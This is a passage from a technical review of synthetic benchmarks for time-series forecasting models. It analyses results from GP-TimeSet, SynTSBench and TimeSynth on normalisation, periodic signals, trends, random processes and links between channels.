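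Normalisation does not increase error on the periodic data, as expected, because a 96-step window contains exactly four 24-step cycles and so always has the same average as the series. The rational quadratic kernel has slow components that shift the window's level, and normalisation increases error much more on that data. The increase is largest on the combined data. DLinear's average error there is 1.03, so its large lead seems to come mostly from staying near the mean, which the normalised models can't do.

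The one clear exception is the squared exponential data at 192 steps, where NLinear scores 0.56 and DLinear 0.68. Following the level of the series improves the score if that level persists by chance through much of the test period, as it easily can in a single short test set.

TimeFlex provides more direct evidence, because Hankemeier and Schilling tested the same model with and without RevIN. In most experiments RevIN made the forecasts worse, which they suggest may be because normalising first makes the decomposition less accurate. This can't be the reason if the moving average pads the window by repeating its end values, as is usual. Subtracting a constant from the window only subtracts it from the trend, and dividing the window by a constant divides both the trend and the remainder by it, so the split is the same. The loss of the level is a simpler explanation, and it applies equally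 to TimeFlex, NLinear and RLinear.

A similar loss of accuracy occurs on real data. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained PatchTST with different kinds of normalisation and tested it on new dates and on sensors or customers outside the training data. With a window of 168 steps and a horizon of 24, replacing standard scaling with RevIN cut the MSE on Electricity from 23.55 to 0.93 but raised it on Traffic from 6.51 to 7.30, averaged over five training runs. Levels on Traffic differ little between sensors and periods, so there is little for RevIN to correct.

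Berthelier and colleagues illustrate the loss with a signal that rises until it reaches a ceiling. Two windows can have the same shape, one far below the ceiling and one just under it. The first continues to rise and the second flattens out, but a model with instance normalisation receives identical input for both. RevIN's learned scale and shift don't help, since they are the same for every window. Removing the scale and shift changed almost none of the scores.

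### Fourier transforms and four unrelated channels

Hankemeier and Schilling base the claim about wavelets on WaveMask's lead over DLinear. WaveMask has the lower error in 15 of the 20 settings, but the difference is never more than 2%. WaveMask uses wavelets only to create additional training series for DLinear, which makes the forecasts. The comparison therefore shows a small benefit from extra training data and provides little evidence about forecasting in the frequency domain.

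The Fourier transform is part of TimeFlex itself, and switching it off made the forecasts worse on almost all datasets. Hankemeier and Schilling apply it only to the seasonal part because, they argue, it makes recurring patterns easier to find but loses information about trends. The transform loses no information, because the phases preserve the timing and the inverse transform recovers the window exactly. But it does change the input to the convolutions, whose filters now slide over neighbouring frequencies instead of neighbouring hours.

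A 24-step cycle is an especially easy case for this design. The Fourier frequencies of a 96-step window are whole numbers of cycles per window, so the daily cycle falls exactly on four cycles per window and its harmonics on eight, twelve and sixteen. A 25-step cycle would spread over several neighbouring frequencies. Testing whether the transform helps with cycles in general would require varying the period.

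A two-dimensional transform, over time and across the four channels, did better than the ordinary one on every dataset except the combined one. Hankemeier and Schilling explain that exchanging information between the channels helps because they are "provably correlated", but the channels are independent draws from the same kernel, so they have no shared signal to extract. The transform across channels mixes them with weights of equal size, which essentially produces more unrelated series with that kernel.

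In the paper's ablation, the version of TimeFlex that processes each channel separately beat the version that processes them jointly in every setting. This is more consistent with the channels being independent.

The periodic data are a partial exception because each channel repeats one fixed waveform, so a chance resemblance between two channels continues into the test period. If the data are noisy, a model can also locate the current position in the cycle better from four channels than from one. On the other datasets, the advantage of the two-dimensional transform probably comes from chance resemblances within one draw or differences between training runs.

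### How much 876 test steps can show

With a horizon of 720, the test data contain 157 windows if the first forecast can use the end of the validation data as input, and 61 if it can't. Each forecast period starts one step after the previous one, so all 157 contain the same 564 steps. Hankemeier and Schilling skipped this horizon on the Exchange dataset because its 7,589 values hold only nine complete, non-overlapping sequences of input and forecast. A year of GP-TimeSet holds ten such sequences, and only one fits into the test data.

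Even without overlapping windows, neighbouring values of a smooth series carry much of the same information. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of independent values that would give an equally precise average. For n values with correlation ρ_k at a lag of k steps, it is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k}.$$

For a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of ℓ steps, the denominator is about 2.5ℓ unless ℓ is very small. With a length scale of 24 steps, the 876 test values of one channel are equivalent to about 15 independent ones.

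A score averages squared errors, which lose their correlation somewhat faster than the values themselves. For the mean forecast, the correlation between squared errors k steps apart is ρ_k². This gives 21 effective values per channel, or 84 over four independent channels. The squared error of a standard normal value has variance 2, so the standard deviation of the score is √(2/84) = 0.15. The table repeats the calculation for other length scales, assuming scaling with the true mean and variance.

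| Length scale (steps) | Effective values per channel, for an average | Standard deviation of the mean forecast's score, four channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 690 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 29 | 0.11 |
| 24 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 96 | 4 | 0.30 |

With a length scale of 24 steps, the mean forecast could score from about 0.7 to 1.3 on this test set. Most of the best scores on the three more complicated kernels fall within that range.

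The difference between two models' scores is usually more certain than either score, since both models are tested on the same unpredictable movements. DLinear and WaveMask make such similar forecasts that even a small gap between their scores may be reliable for this series. The difference is less certain when one model follows the current level and another returns to the mean, because which one scores better then depends on how the level happened to move in a few weeks of test data.

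The published scores show signs of this. DLinear's error on the combined data is 0.86 at 96 steps, 1.29 at 192, 1.05 at 336 and 0.92 at 720. If the cycle lasts 24 steps, forecasts can't get easier on average as the horizon grows, so much of the rise and fall must come from chance, in the test data or in training. The four horizons also share one draw and one test period, so DLinear's leads at all four don't confirm each other independently.

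Leaderboards with far more data have the same difficulty. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) examined the top ten places of GIFT-Eval, a 28-dataset benchmark for pretrained forecasters. A statistical test found a significant difference between only one of the nine pairs of adjacent places, 9 and 10 (p = 0.036, before correction for the nine comparisons).

### Repeating the draw and the training

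The comparison needs to be repeated with both new series and new training seeds, because both introduce randomness. The random numbers used to generate the series determine which ups and downs the training and test data contain. The training seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training windows.

Hankemeier and Schilling report one score per model and setting, with no measure of spread. Autoformer's errors on the periodic data, which are 0.97 at 96 steps, 0.48 at 192, 0.59 at 336 and 0.83 at 720, suggest that differences between training runs can change a score a great deal. A model that can forecast this cycle over 192 steps can also forecast the first 96 of them, so the model trained for the shorter horizon probably didn't learn the cycle. Brigato and colleagues trained every model with three seeds and found a more extreme case. On Exchange, TimeMixer's MSE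 was 1.40 when they took the best run at each horizon, but 33,705 when they averaged over the runs.

More seeds don't make up for having only one series. Suppose an experimenter measures the difference between two models on R independent realisations, with S training runs on each. If the true difference varies between realisations with standard deviation σ_r, and between runs on the same realisation with σ_s, the variance of the average difference is

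$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{RS}.$$

The number of seeds appears only in the second term. With σ_r = 0.10 and σ_s = 0.05, ten runs on one realisation give a standard error of 0.10, while one run on each of ten realisations gives 0.035. A typical gap of 0.03 between two leading models would still be uncertain at that level. With 100 realisations, the standard error falls to 0.011, which is small enough to detect that gap.

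Extra realisations take little compute to generate, so most of the compute goes to training. Comparing sixteen models on five kernels at four horizons requires training 320 networks for a single realisation. Ten realisations would require 3,200, slightly fewer than Brigato and colleagues trained for their comparison on real data.

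## Periodic signals and whether a learned cycle carries over

Forecasting a new series can be much harder for a model than forecasting the next stretch of the series it was trained on, especially if the data are periodic. A model trained on a 24-hour cycle may forecast that cycle almost perfectly and still fail on a 20-hour one. Two testbeds support opposite conclusions about linear models on periodic data, probably because one tests them on the cycle they were trained on and the other on new cycles.

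### Two past values determine a sine wave

A sine wave with a period of p steps advances by the same angle, ω = 360°/p, at every step. Whatever its amplitude and starting point, it follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1},$$

because sin(a + ω) + sin(a − ω) = 2 cos(ω) sin(a). For a period of 24 steps, ω is 15° and 2 cos(ω) is 1.932. If the last two values are 0.259 and 0.500, the next one is 1.932 × 0.500 − 0.259 = 0.707. Applying the rule h times gives

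$$x_{t+h} = \frac{\sin((h+1)\omega)\,x_t - \sin(h\omega)\,x_{t-1}}{\sin\omega}.$$

Any future value of a sine wave is a weighted sum of two past values, so a linear model can represent it exactly. The weights depend only on the frequency and the horizon. A sum of K sine waves needs 2K past values, so a window of 96 steps is enough for up to 48 sine waves. The window doesn't have to contain a full cycle.

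Noise makes short rules like this unreliable. For a period of 200 steps, the forecast a quarter of a cycle ahead is about 32 times the difference between the last two values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each value would cause a forecast error with a standard deviation of 0.45. A rule that uses the whole window can average out much of this noise.

### The same weights on another cycle

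For a period of 24 and a forecast 12 steps ahead, the formula gives a weight of −1 to the last value and 0 to the one before. The forecast is therefore the last value with its sign reversed, which is correct because 12 steps are half a cycle. If the period is 20, 12 steps cover 216° instead of 180°, so the same forecast is 36° out of phase. A forecast with the right amplitude and a phase error of δ has an MSE of 4 sin²(δ/2) times the signal's variance, or 38% of the variance for a 36° error.

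Many other sets of weights are also exact for a period of 24, because the window holds far more than two values. They give very different errors when the period changes to 20:

| Rule for 12 steps ahead | MSE / variance, period 24 | MSE / variance, period 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Last value with its sign reversed | 0 | 0.38 |
| Value 24 steps before the target | 0 | 1.38 |
| Smallest weights that fit, 96-step window | 0 | 1.57 |

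The last two rules do worse on the new period than always predicting the mean, which scores 1. Gradient descent starting from weights of zero converges to the third rule. Training on only one cycle does not favor the first rule over the others.

A linear model can also be exact for both periods, if it uses four past values:

$$x_{t+1} = 3.834\,x_t - 5.675\,x_{t-1} + 3.834\,x_{t-2} - x_{t-3}.$$

The drawback is greater sensitivity to noise. Independent noise in the inputs adds 63 times its variance to this forecast's error variance, compared with 4.7 times for the two-value rule for period 24. Each additional period requires two more input values, and the weights generally grow.

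A nonlinear model has another option. It can measure the frequency from the window, for example with

$$2\cos(\omega) = \frac{x_t + x_{t-2}}{x_{t-1}},$$

and then apply the two-value rule. This works for any period, but a linear model can't do it because it can't divide one input by another.

### Near-perfect linear forecasts in SynTSBench

Tan and colleagues trained their models on ten periodic signals without noise. The table shows the MSE of six models on seven of these signals, averaged over horizons of 24, 48, 96 and 192 steps.

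| Signal | DLinear | PaiFilter | TimesNet | PatchTST | SegRNN | Autoformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, period 200 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 | 0.014 | 0.0005 | 0.645 |
| Sine, period 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.011 |
| Five sines | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.323 | 0.639 |
| Ten sines | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.732 | 0.772 |
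| Triangle wave | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00005 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Sawtooth wave | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00003 | 0.008 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Square wave | 0.107 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.157 | 0.292 |

DLinear has the lowest error on seven of the ten signals, including every sum of sine waves. Its forecasts are nearly exact even when the period is 200 steps and the 96-step window covers less than half a cycle.

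Most of the gaps between models don't matter in practice. TimesNet's MSE on the sine with period 20 is thousands of times DLinear's, but its typical error is only about 0.4% of the signal's standard deviation, which measurement noise in real data would hide. The errors of Autoformer and SegRNN on five and ten sines are large enough to matter. Autoformer relies on similarities between stretches of the window, which may explain why it fails on the 200-step cycle, where the window contains no repetition.

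PatchTST's MSE is between 0.0079 and 0.0089 on eight of the ten signals, from a single sine to a sawtooth. Because the error barely changes across these signals, it probably comes from the training settings rather than from difficulty with a particular waveform.

These tests measure fitting, because the training and test data come from the same series. A sine with a period of exactly 20 steps has only 20 different windows, and the 3,500 training steps contain each one many times. A lookup table of training windows would also forecast the test data perfectly.

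### Worse linear forecasts in TimeSynth

Haque and colleagues generated 100 signals for each of three families, and used 70 for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. Each signal lasts 300 seconds, with ten values per second. The models receive 50 steps (5 seconds) and forecast the next 100.

The first family is the sine wave with a linear trend and a drifting amplitude. In the second, the phase speeds up and slows down periodically:

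$$s(t) = A\sin\big(2\pi f t + \beta\sin(2\pi f_{\text{mod}}t)\big) + \text{offset}.$$

The third family adds two such waves. Haque and colleagues fitted the first family to recordings of blood volume pulse and the other two to electrocardiograms, then drew new parameters from the resulting ranges. The training frequencies run from 0.85 to 1.10 cycles per second in the first family and from 0.68 to 1.41 in the others, so most windows contain three to seven cycles.

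The table gives errors on noise-free test signals, averaged over the three families. Haque and colleagues measured the mean absolute error (MAE), compared the strongest frequency in the forecast with that in the true signal, and measured how far the forecast was out of phase with the true signal. They don't state the unit of the phase error, but it appears to be degrees.

| Model | Type | MAE | Frequency error | Phase error |
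|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICN-Mean | Convolutional | 0.011 | 0.001 | 6.6 |
| PatchTST | Transformer | 0.027 | 0.001 | 6.8 |
| N-BEATS | MLP | 0.028 | 0.014 | 22.0 |
| Basic transformer | Transformer | 0.042 | 0.030 | 29.0 |
| MLinear | Two-layer MLP | 0.051 | 0.021 | 41.3 |
| DLinear | Linear | 0.079 | 0.032 | 54.4 |
| Linear | Linear | 0.081 | 0.036 | 55.0 |
| FITS | Linear | 0.089 | 0.047 | 62.5 |
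| Autoformer | Transformer | 0.089 | 0.106 | 73.3 |

DLinear's MAE is about seven times that of MICN-Mean. In a statistical test, six of the nine nonlinear models had a significantly lower MAE than the plain linear model. The exceptions were MLinear, the convolutional ModernTCN, and Autoformer, which does badly in both testbeds.

Haque and colleagues conclude that linear models "collapse" to a simple oscillation or the global average. The claim about the global average seems too strong. Signals in the first family start with an amplitude of 1, so predicting their average would give an MAE of at least about 0.6, unless the team rescaled them to a much smaller range. An MAE of 0.08 is far below that.

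### Fitting one cycle or forecasting many

Differences in frequency largely explain the conflict. In SynTSBench, DLinear learns weights for one series whose frequencies never change, whereas in TimeSynth one set of weights has to work for 70 training signals with different frequencies and then for 20 new ones. The slowest and fastest signals in the first family differ by 0.25 cycles per second, so if they are in phase at the start of the ten-second forecast, they have opposite signs after two seconds. A linear model that can't separate the two minimizes squared error by predicting a damped oscillation.

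Haque and colleagues instead attribute the linear models' large errors on the first family to its drift. But when the frequency is fixed, a weighted sum of six past values forecasts that family exactly, whatever the trend, amplitude drift and phase, so the changing frequency is a more likely cause. The same reasoning applies to the phase-modulated families, because each of their signals is a sum of sine waves at fixed frequencies.

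The two experiments also differ in other ways. With 50 inputs, a linear model could in principle be exact for 25 frequencies at once, but this would need very large weights. Haque and colleagues trained their linear models with a weight decay of 0.01, which penalises large weights, and their nonlinear models with 0.001 or less. Some of the gap could therefore come from the training settings.

There are really two difficulties here, serving several frequencies with one set of weights and coping with unseen ones. Four kinds of test tell them apart:

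| Training data | Test data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One series | Later part of the same series | SynTSBench |
| Series with different cycles | Later parts of the same series | Several channels with shared weights |
| Series with different cycles | New series, cycles in the same range | TimeSynth |
| Series with different cycles | New series, cycles outside that range | TimeSynth with shifted frequencies |

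A linear model with shared weights should struggle even in the second row, where every test cycle also occurs in training. Li and colleagues, who introduced RLinear, found something similar. According to Janssen and colleagues' summary of that work, a linear map captures periodic patterns well but has trouble when the channels have different periods, and giving each channel its own weights helps. Running DLinear and MICN on all four kinds of test, with plain sine waves and the same training settings, would show directly how much each difficulty contributes.

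### Frequencies outside the training range

In the last kind of test, Haque and colleagues tested the same trained models on newly generated signals in four other frequency ranges, two below the training range and two above it. For the drifting sines, each range is 0.25 cycles per second wide, and the test frequencies are as low as 0.35 and as high as 1.60. For both phase-modulated families, the lowest range runs from 0 to 0.34 cycles per second, and the highest ends at 2.88, about twice the fastest training frequency.

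Haque and colleagues report the results as plots. On the drifting sines, the linear models' MAE rose sharply, while PatchTST and MICN followed the amplitude better than N-BEATS. All models' frequency errors grew with distance from the training range. The nonlinear models kept a small advantage just outside the range but became unstable further away. The linear models' phase errors hardly changed, but they were already high on the training frequencies.

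The nonlinear models seem to have learned something that works only for frequencies close to those in the training data. A network that had learned to measure the frequency and apply the two-value rule would not fail in this way, because that rule holds at every frequency.

The lowest frequency range for the phase-modulated families combines an unfamiliar frequency with an incomplete cycle, because a signal below 0.2 cycles per second takes longer than the 50-step window to complete one cycle.

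An older experiment shows that a network can fail even on a frequency between those it was trained on. *Data-Centric Benchmarking of Neural Network Architectures for the Univariate Time Series Forecasting Task* (Schlieper, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2024) compared basic versions of three architectures: a convolutional network, a transformer and an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The input was a noisy sine wave whose amplitude changed twice. The networks had to output a wave at half the frequency, first with the larger of the first two amplitudes and then with the smaller. They therefore had to find and compare the amplitudes as well as continue a cycle.

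Training used periods of 8, 16, 64 and 128 steps, and the test set also included a period of 32. Over the whole test set, the LSTM had an MAE of 0.054, the convolutional network 0.071 and the transformer 0.073. On period 32 alone, the LSTM's MAE was 0.096, hardly better than the 0.099 of a mean forecast on the full test set. The correct output for period 32 has a period of 64, which no training output had. Four training frequencies were apparently too few for the networks to learn a general rule, whereas the 70 signals in TimeSynth cover their range densely.

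The LSTM's lead depended on the task. When Schlieper and colleagues varied the length of an irrelevant stretch between the useful information and the forecast, the transformer had the lowest MAE, at 0.040 against 0.043 for the LSTM, but the difference was not significant. When they varied the length of the series, the LSTM again had the lowest MAE, at 0.034, and was the only model that forecast well at a length missing from the training data.

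### Windows shorter than a cycle

Janssen and colleagues found that all four models they tested did much worse when the window was shorter than a cycle. They trained RLinear, iTransformer, S-Mamba and Autoformer on noiseless signals in several frequency bands, using datasets with 35,040 hourly steps and 800 channels, and a window and horizon of 96 steps each. The slowest band had periods from 70 steps up to the whole series, while the best band had periods between 5.4 and 5.8 steps. Averaged over models and waveforms, the MSE was about 0.575 higher in the slowest band than in the best. Once a full cycle fitted in the window, frequency made little difference, except for Autoformer.

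They explain that a model mistakes an incomplete cycle for a trend. This can happen, but DLinear's result on the 200-step sine shows that it doesn't have to. A channel in this testbed can combine several waves, and slow waves with different periods look very similar over 96 steps. Weights that give an exact forecast still exist if there aren't too many waves, but they are large and gradient descent approaches them slowly. Janssen and colleagues trained for five epochs, while Tan and colleagues mostly trained for 30.

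Slow training may also explain why RLinear does poorly on fast sine waves, with an MSE of 0.313 on noiseless data with periods of 5.4 to 5.8 steps. All the frequencies in this band lie within 1.4 cycles per window of one another, which makes them hard to separate and slows training. Janssen and colleagues argue instead that a linear model of separate channels can't express the complex links between 800 of them, but a channel made of a few sine waves can be forecast exactly from its own past, without the others. The channels don't have to share weights either, since RLinear's 7.5 million parameters match 800 separate maps from 96 inputs to 96 outputs. Computing the weights with a formula, as Toner and Darlow did on real data, would show whether training is the problem.

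A linear model cannot forecast some cycles correctly from a short window. Tan and colleagues generated a triangle wave that rises from −1 to 1 in 200 steps and falls back in another 200. With a 96-step window, the model often receives only a straight line and has to infer the turning point from the line's level. If the window shows a rising line that ends at 0, 0.5 or 1, the correct forecast 48 steps ahead is 0.48, 0.98 or 0.52, respectively. A linear rule that fits the first two cases would forecast 1.48 for the third.

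Instance normalisation causes a worse problem, because it makes all these rising windows identical. TSMixer, which has no normalisation in this set-up, turned at the right point, while most of the normalised models kept going in the same direction or turned at the wrong time. iTransformer did far better with all its normalisation layers removed. These included layers inside the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate instance normalisation, but instance normalisation is the likely cause because it makes the inputs identical.

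### Do models prefer certain waveforms?

Janssen and colleagues also compared sine waves with smoothed sawtooth and square waves. RLinear and iTransformer had their lowest errors on sine waves, while S-Mamba and Autoformer had theirs on sawtooth waves. With periods of 5.4 to 5.8 steps, Autoformer's MSE was 0.088 on the sawtooth, 0.175 on the sine and 0.212 on the square wave. S-Mamba's was 0.044 on the sawtooth and about 0.08 to 0.09 on the other two. The researchers ran each setting nine times, using three draws of the data and three training seeds. Each model still did best on the same waveform when they added noise.

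They suggest that Autoformer's decomposition and S-Mamba's changing internal state suit the sawtooth's sharp drops. However, their formula for the sawtooth is

$$g = \arcsin\big(\tanh(10\cos x)\,\sin x\big).$$

Adding half a turn to x reverses the sign of both the cosine and the sine, which leaves g unchanged. The sawtooth therefore repeats every half turn, twice as often as the sine and square waves it is compared with. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the waves being compared differ in frequency as well as waveform.

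This could partly explain why Autoformer does better on the sawtooth. In the band with nominal periods of 23 to 35 steps, the sawtooth repeats every 12 to 18 steps. The usual 25-step moving average removes most of a cycle that short from the trend, but leaves in more of a 35-step cycle. Consistent with this, Autoformer improved a great deal at higher frequencies on sine and square waves but only slightly on the sawtooth. The doubled frequency is a less convincing explanation in the band with nominal periods of 5.4 to 5.8 steps, where all the cycles are much shorter than 25 steps. But the architectural explanation doesn't work there, because a sawtooth that repeats every 2.7 to 2.9 steps has no visible ramp or sharp drop.

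### Why every model fails on the square wave

All 15 models in SynTSBench have an MSE of at least 0.085 on the square wave, where the stated optimum is zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the wave's sudden jumps, which they say most architectures smooth out or surround with oscillations. But the sawtooth also jumps once per cycle, and DLinear's MSE on it is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a wave repeats after a whole number of steps and the window contains a full cycle, a linear model only has to copy the last cycle, however abrupt the jumps are.

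The similarity of the scores suggests a problem in the data. Ten of the 15 models, including linear, convolutional and transformer models, have an MSE between 0.105 and 0.123. Tan and colleagues define the square wave as the sign of a sine,

$$y = A\cdot\text{sgn}(\sin(2\pi f t)).$$

If the period is 20 steps, as it is for one of their sine waves, the sine is exactly zero at two points in each cycle. A computer usually returns a tiny rounding error there instead, such as 10⁻¹⁶ or −10⁻¹⁶, which the sign function turns into +1 or −1. These signs can vary irregularly from cycle to cycle.

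In that case, two of every 20 values are practically random. A model that forecasts the other 18 perfectly and predicts 0 for these two has an MSE of 2/20 = 0.1, just below most of the observed scores. N-HiTS scores 0.085, which would be possible if the rounding errors follow a partly predictable pattern or one sign is more common than the other.

This explanation is a conjecture because the paper doesn't give the square wave's frequency. A period that isn't a whole number of steps could also cause errors, since the jumps would shift by a step from one cycle to the next. Moving the sampling times by half a step would test the rounding explanation, because no point of a 20-step wave would then fall on a zero of the sine. If DLinear's error dropped to nearly zero after that change, the jumps would not be the cause.

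## Trends, random dependence, noise and links between variables

A noiseless cycle repeats values from the training data, whereas a growing trend moves beyond them and a random process never repeats exactly. Trends and randomness therefore test other parts of a model.

### Trends

Tan and colleagues generated eleven trends without noise, so the optimal error is zero. The trends include straight lines, quadratic and exponential growth, S-shaped curves that level off, and a single step. The table shows the MSE of eight models on four of these trends, averaged over horizons of 24 to 192 steps.

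| Model | Linear | Exponential | Quadratic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0023 | 0.0039 |
| PaiFilter | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.000003 | 0.000006 |
| iTransformer | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0009 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| PatchTST | 0.00006 | 0.054 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| TimeLLM | 0.0001 | 0.098 | 0.0005 | 0.000006 |
| TSMixer | 0.0007 | 1.32 | 0.025 | 0.0010 |
| SegRNN | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.96 | 0.0021 | 0.0005 |
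| Autoformer | 0.0020 | 8.45 | 0.038 | 0.0018 |

Exponential growth separates the models most clearly. On the other ten trends, no model has an error above 0.05.

Suppose an exponential series grows tenfold over the 5,000 steps. After scaling with the mean and standard deviation of the first 70%, the highest training value is 2.2, while the test values run from 3.4 to 6.6. A model that kept forecasting the highest training value would have an MSE of about 8. (The paper doesn't give the growth rate, so the similarity to Autoformer's 8.45 may be a coincidence.)

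DLinear extrapolates well here because the value of an exponential series h steps ahead is a fixed multiple of its current value, plus a constant after scaling. The same holds for a straight line and a negative exponential. DLinear's error is below 10⁻⁷ on only these three trends, and is at least 7 × 10⁻⁵ on the other eight. On a quadratic curve, the forecast also depends on the current slope, which is harder to learn to use because it varies much less than the level within the training windows.

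Instance normalisation gives nonlinear networks another way to forecast an exponential series. Each window of the series is an enlarged copy of the earlier ones, so all windows become identical once the model subtracts each window's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The network then has to learn only one output, and undoing the normalisation scales it up by the right amount. Networks don't always learn this output accurately, as PatchTST's error of 0.054 shows.

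SegRNN adjusts for the level of each input window but not its scale. According to *SegRNN* (2023), the model subtracts the window's last value from the input and adds it back to the output. This makes all windows of a straight line identical, but windows of an exponential series still get steeper over time. Consistent with this, SegRNN's error is tiny on the line and 1.96 on the exponential. The other two models with errors above 0.1 on the exponential, TSMixer and Autoformer, have no instance normalisation at all.

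The step function doesn't test how models handle a break. A jump in the test period would have caused large errors, but ten of the fifteen models have an MSE below 0.0001. The jump must therefore come before the test period, so the models only had to continue a constant level.

Janssen and colleagues found that adding trends to their periodic signals lowered the error of all four models they tested. They suggest that a trend gives the optimiser a sense of direction. A simpler explanation is that, because they scale every signal to unit variance, adding a trend leaves less of the variance for the cycles, which are harder to forecast than the trend.

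### Random dependence

An ARMA(1,1) process with mean zero follows the rule

$$x_t = \varphi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta \varepsilon_{t-1},$$

where the ε are independent random shocks. The optimal forecast for the next step is φ times the last value plus θ times the last shock, and each further step multiplies the forecast by φ. If φ is 0.8 and the first forecast is 2, the next two are 1.6 and 1.28.

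Tan and colleagues also generated a random walk and a process with a dependence at a lag of 50 steps. They measured the MSE over ten steps in each series' original units. ARIMA, the classical method, is a proxy for the optimum on the ARMA processes.

| Forecast | ARMA(1,1) | Lag of 50 steps | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 6.09 | 1.01 | – |
| Mean | 8.71 | 1.98 | – |
| Last value | 9.24 | 3.94 | 5.38 |
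| DLinear | 6.47 | 1.04 | 11.24 |
| SegRNN | 6.61 | 1.98 | 5.51 |
| TimeKAN | 6.68 | 1.06 | 5.76 |
| TSMixer | 7.14 | 1.13 | 84.49 |
| PatchTST | 7.60 | 1.14 | 6.60 |
| iTransformer | 8.24 | 1.20 | 8.00 |
| Autoformer | 8.68 | 2.01 | 25.95 |
| N-HiTS | 9.96 | 1.89 | 21.82 |

On ARMA(1,1), DLinear achieves 86% of ARIMA's improvement over the mean forecast, iTransformer 18% and Autoformer 1%. The optimal forecast is linear if the shocks are Gaussian, so the networks' extra flexibility mainly makes overfitting easier. ARIMA has only a few parameters to estimate. It also had slightly more data, because it trained on 80% of the series instead of 70% and could use the whole history for each forecast. On ARMA(2,2), even ARIMA improves on the mean forecast by only 13%, and six of the fifteen networks do worse than the mean.

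The scores for the lag of 50 steps suggest that each value is about 0.7 times the value 50 steps earlier, plus noise of variance 1. A linear model needs just one weight for each future step, and DLinear, which is linear, scores close to ARIMA. SegRNN does no better than the mean forecast. It reads the window in segments and updates a memory after each one. Tan and colleagues set the segment length to 2, so the memory has to retain the relevant values through 20 to 25 updates. Longer segments might well have changed this result.

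On a random walk with steps of variance 1, the last-value forecast has an expected mean squared error of (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 over 10 steps. SegRNN makes this forecast whenever its network outputs zero, which explains why its error is so close to 5.5.

DLinear could copy the last value too, but training has to find weights that sum to exactly 1. If they sum to 0.95 and the series has moved 50 units above its training mean, the forecast is 2.5 units too low. This adds 6.25 to the squared error, about as much as DLinear's actual gap to the optimum. A move of that size is not unusual after several thousand steps. TSMixer has the same problem with the level, and its nonlinear layers also have to handle inputs they never received in training.

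On white noise, where the mean forecast is optimal, TSMixer has the lowest error of all the networks (0.988, against 0.986 for the mean). Predicting the window's average adds only about 1/96 of the variance to the error, because an average of 96 independent values has that variance. Instance normalisation therefore barely increases the error on white noise, and it prevents very large errors on a random walk.

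### Links between variables

Tan and colleagues also generated pairs of channels in which one can be used to predict the other. The first channel is white noise, and the second is a copy of it delayed by 5, 10, 24 or 48 steps.

With a delay of two steps, suppose the first channel ends with 0.8 and 0.5. The next two values of the second channel will then be 0.8 and 0.5, and everything after that is unpredictable. With a delay of k steps and a horizon of 96, the optimal forecast has no error on the first k steps of the second channel. Averaged over both channels, the expected optimum is

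$$1 - \frac{k}{192},$$

which is 0.75 for a delay of 48 steps. The printed optimum is 0.727, probably because the noise was slightly weaker in the test data. Dividing each printed optimum by this formula gives the approximate score of the mean forecast, which the original table lacks.

| Forecast | Delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 24 | Delay 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 1.017 | 0.957 | 0.886 | 0.727 |
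| Mean (calculated) | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| TimesNet | 1.045 | 0.982 | 0.901 | 0.752 |
| TSMixer | 1.045 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.753 |
| iTransformer | 1.079 | 1.018 | 0.928 | 0.774 |
| Autoformer | 1.093 | 1.026 | 1.021 | 0.915 |
| DLinear | 1.093 | 1.053 | 1.041 | 1.003 |
| PatchTST | 1.143 | 1.095 | 1.076 | 1.035 |

DLinear and PatchTST forecast each channel from its own past alone. The second channel's past is white noise, so the best these designs can do is forecast the mean, however long they train and however much data they get. TimesNet and TSMixer combine the channels and achieve about 90% of the possible improvement at a delay of 48 steps.

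Combining channels isn't enough by itself, since Autoformer also receives both channels but achieves less than a quarter of the possible improvement. At a delay of 5 steps, only 2.6% of the variance is predictable, and no model clearly beats the mean forecast. Overfitting easily cancels the small gain from finding such a link.

Models that combine channels also came closest to the optimum when one variable was a nonlinear function of another (TSMixer 0.730, optimum 0.714) or depended on it only under certain conditions (TSMixer 0.833, optimum 0.797). Their advantage was much smaller when the three channels were a sine wave, white noise and their sum. TSMixer scored 0.322, and PaiFilter, which keeps the channels separate, scored 0.331. A model can estimate the sine wave quite well from the noisy sum alone, so having the clean sine wave as well helps little.

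Results on simulated systems are mixed. In a predator-prey model, TSMixer had the lowest error (0.007), but TexFilter, which treats the channels separately, had a lower error (0.020) than TimesNet (0.040). When two populations drive each other, each one's past also contains information about the other.

On simulated supply, demand and prices, PaiFilter had the lowest error, 0.060, while TSMixer's was 1.62. Tan and colleagues suggest that models combining channels may struggle with more complex relationships. However, the three models that failed on exponential growth, TSMixer, SegRNN and Autoformer, also had errors above 1 here, and the only other model that did was N-HiTS. This dataset may therefore test extrapolation more than links between variables.

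### Anomalies and level shifts in the training data

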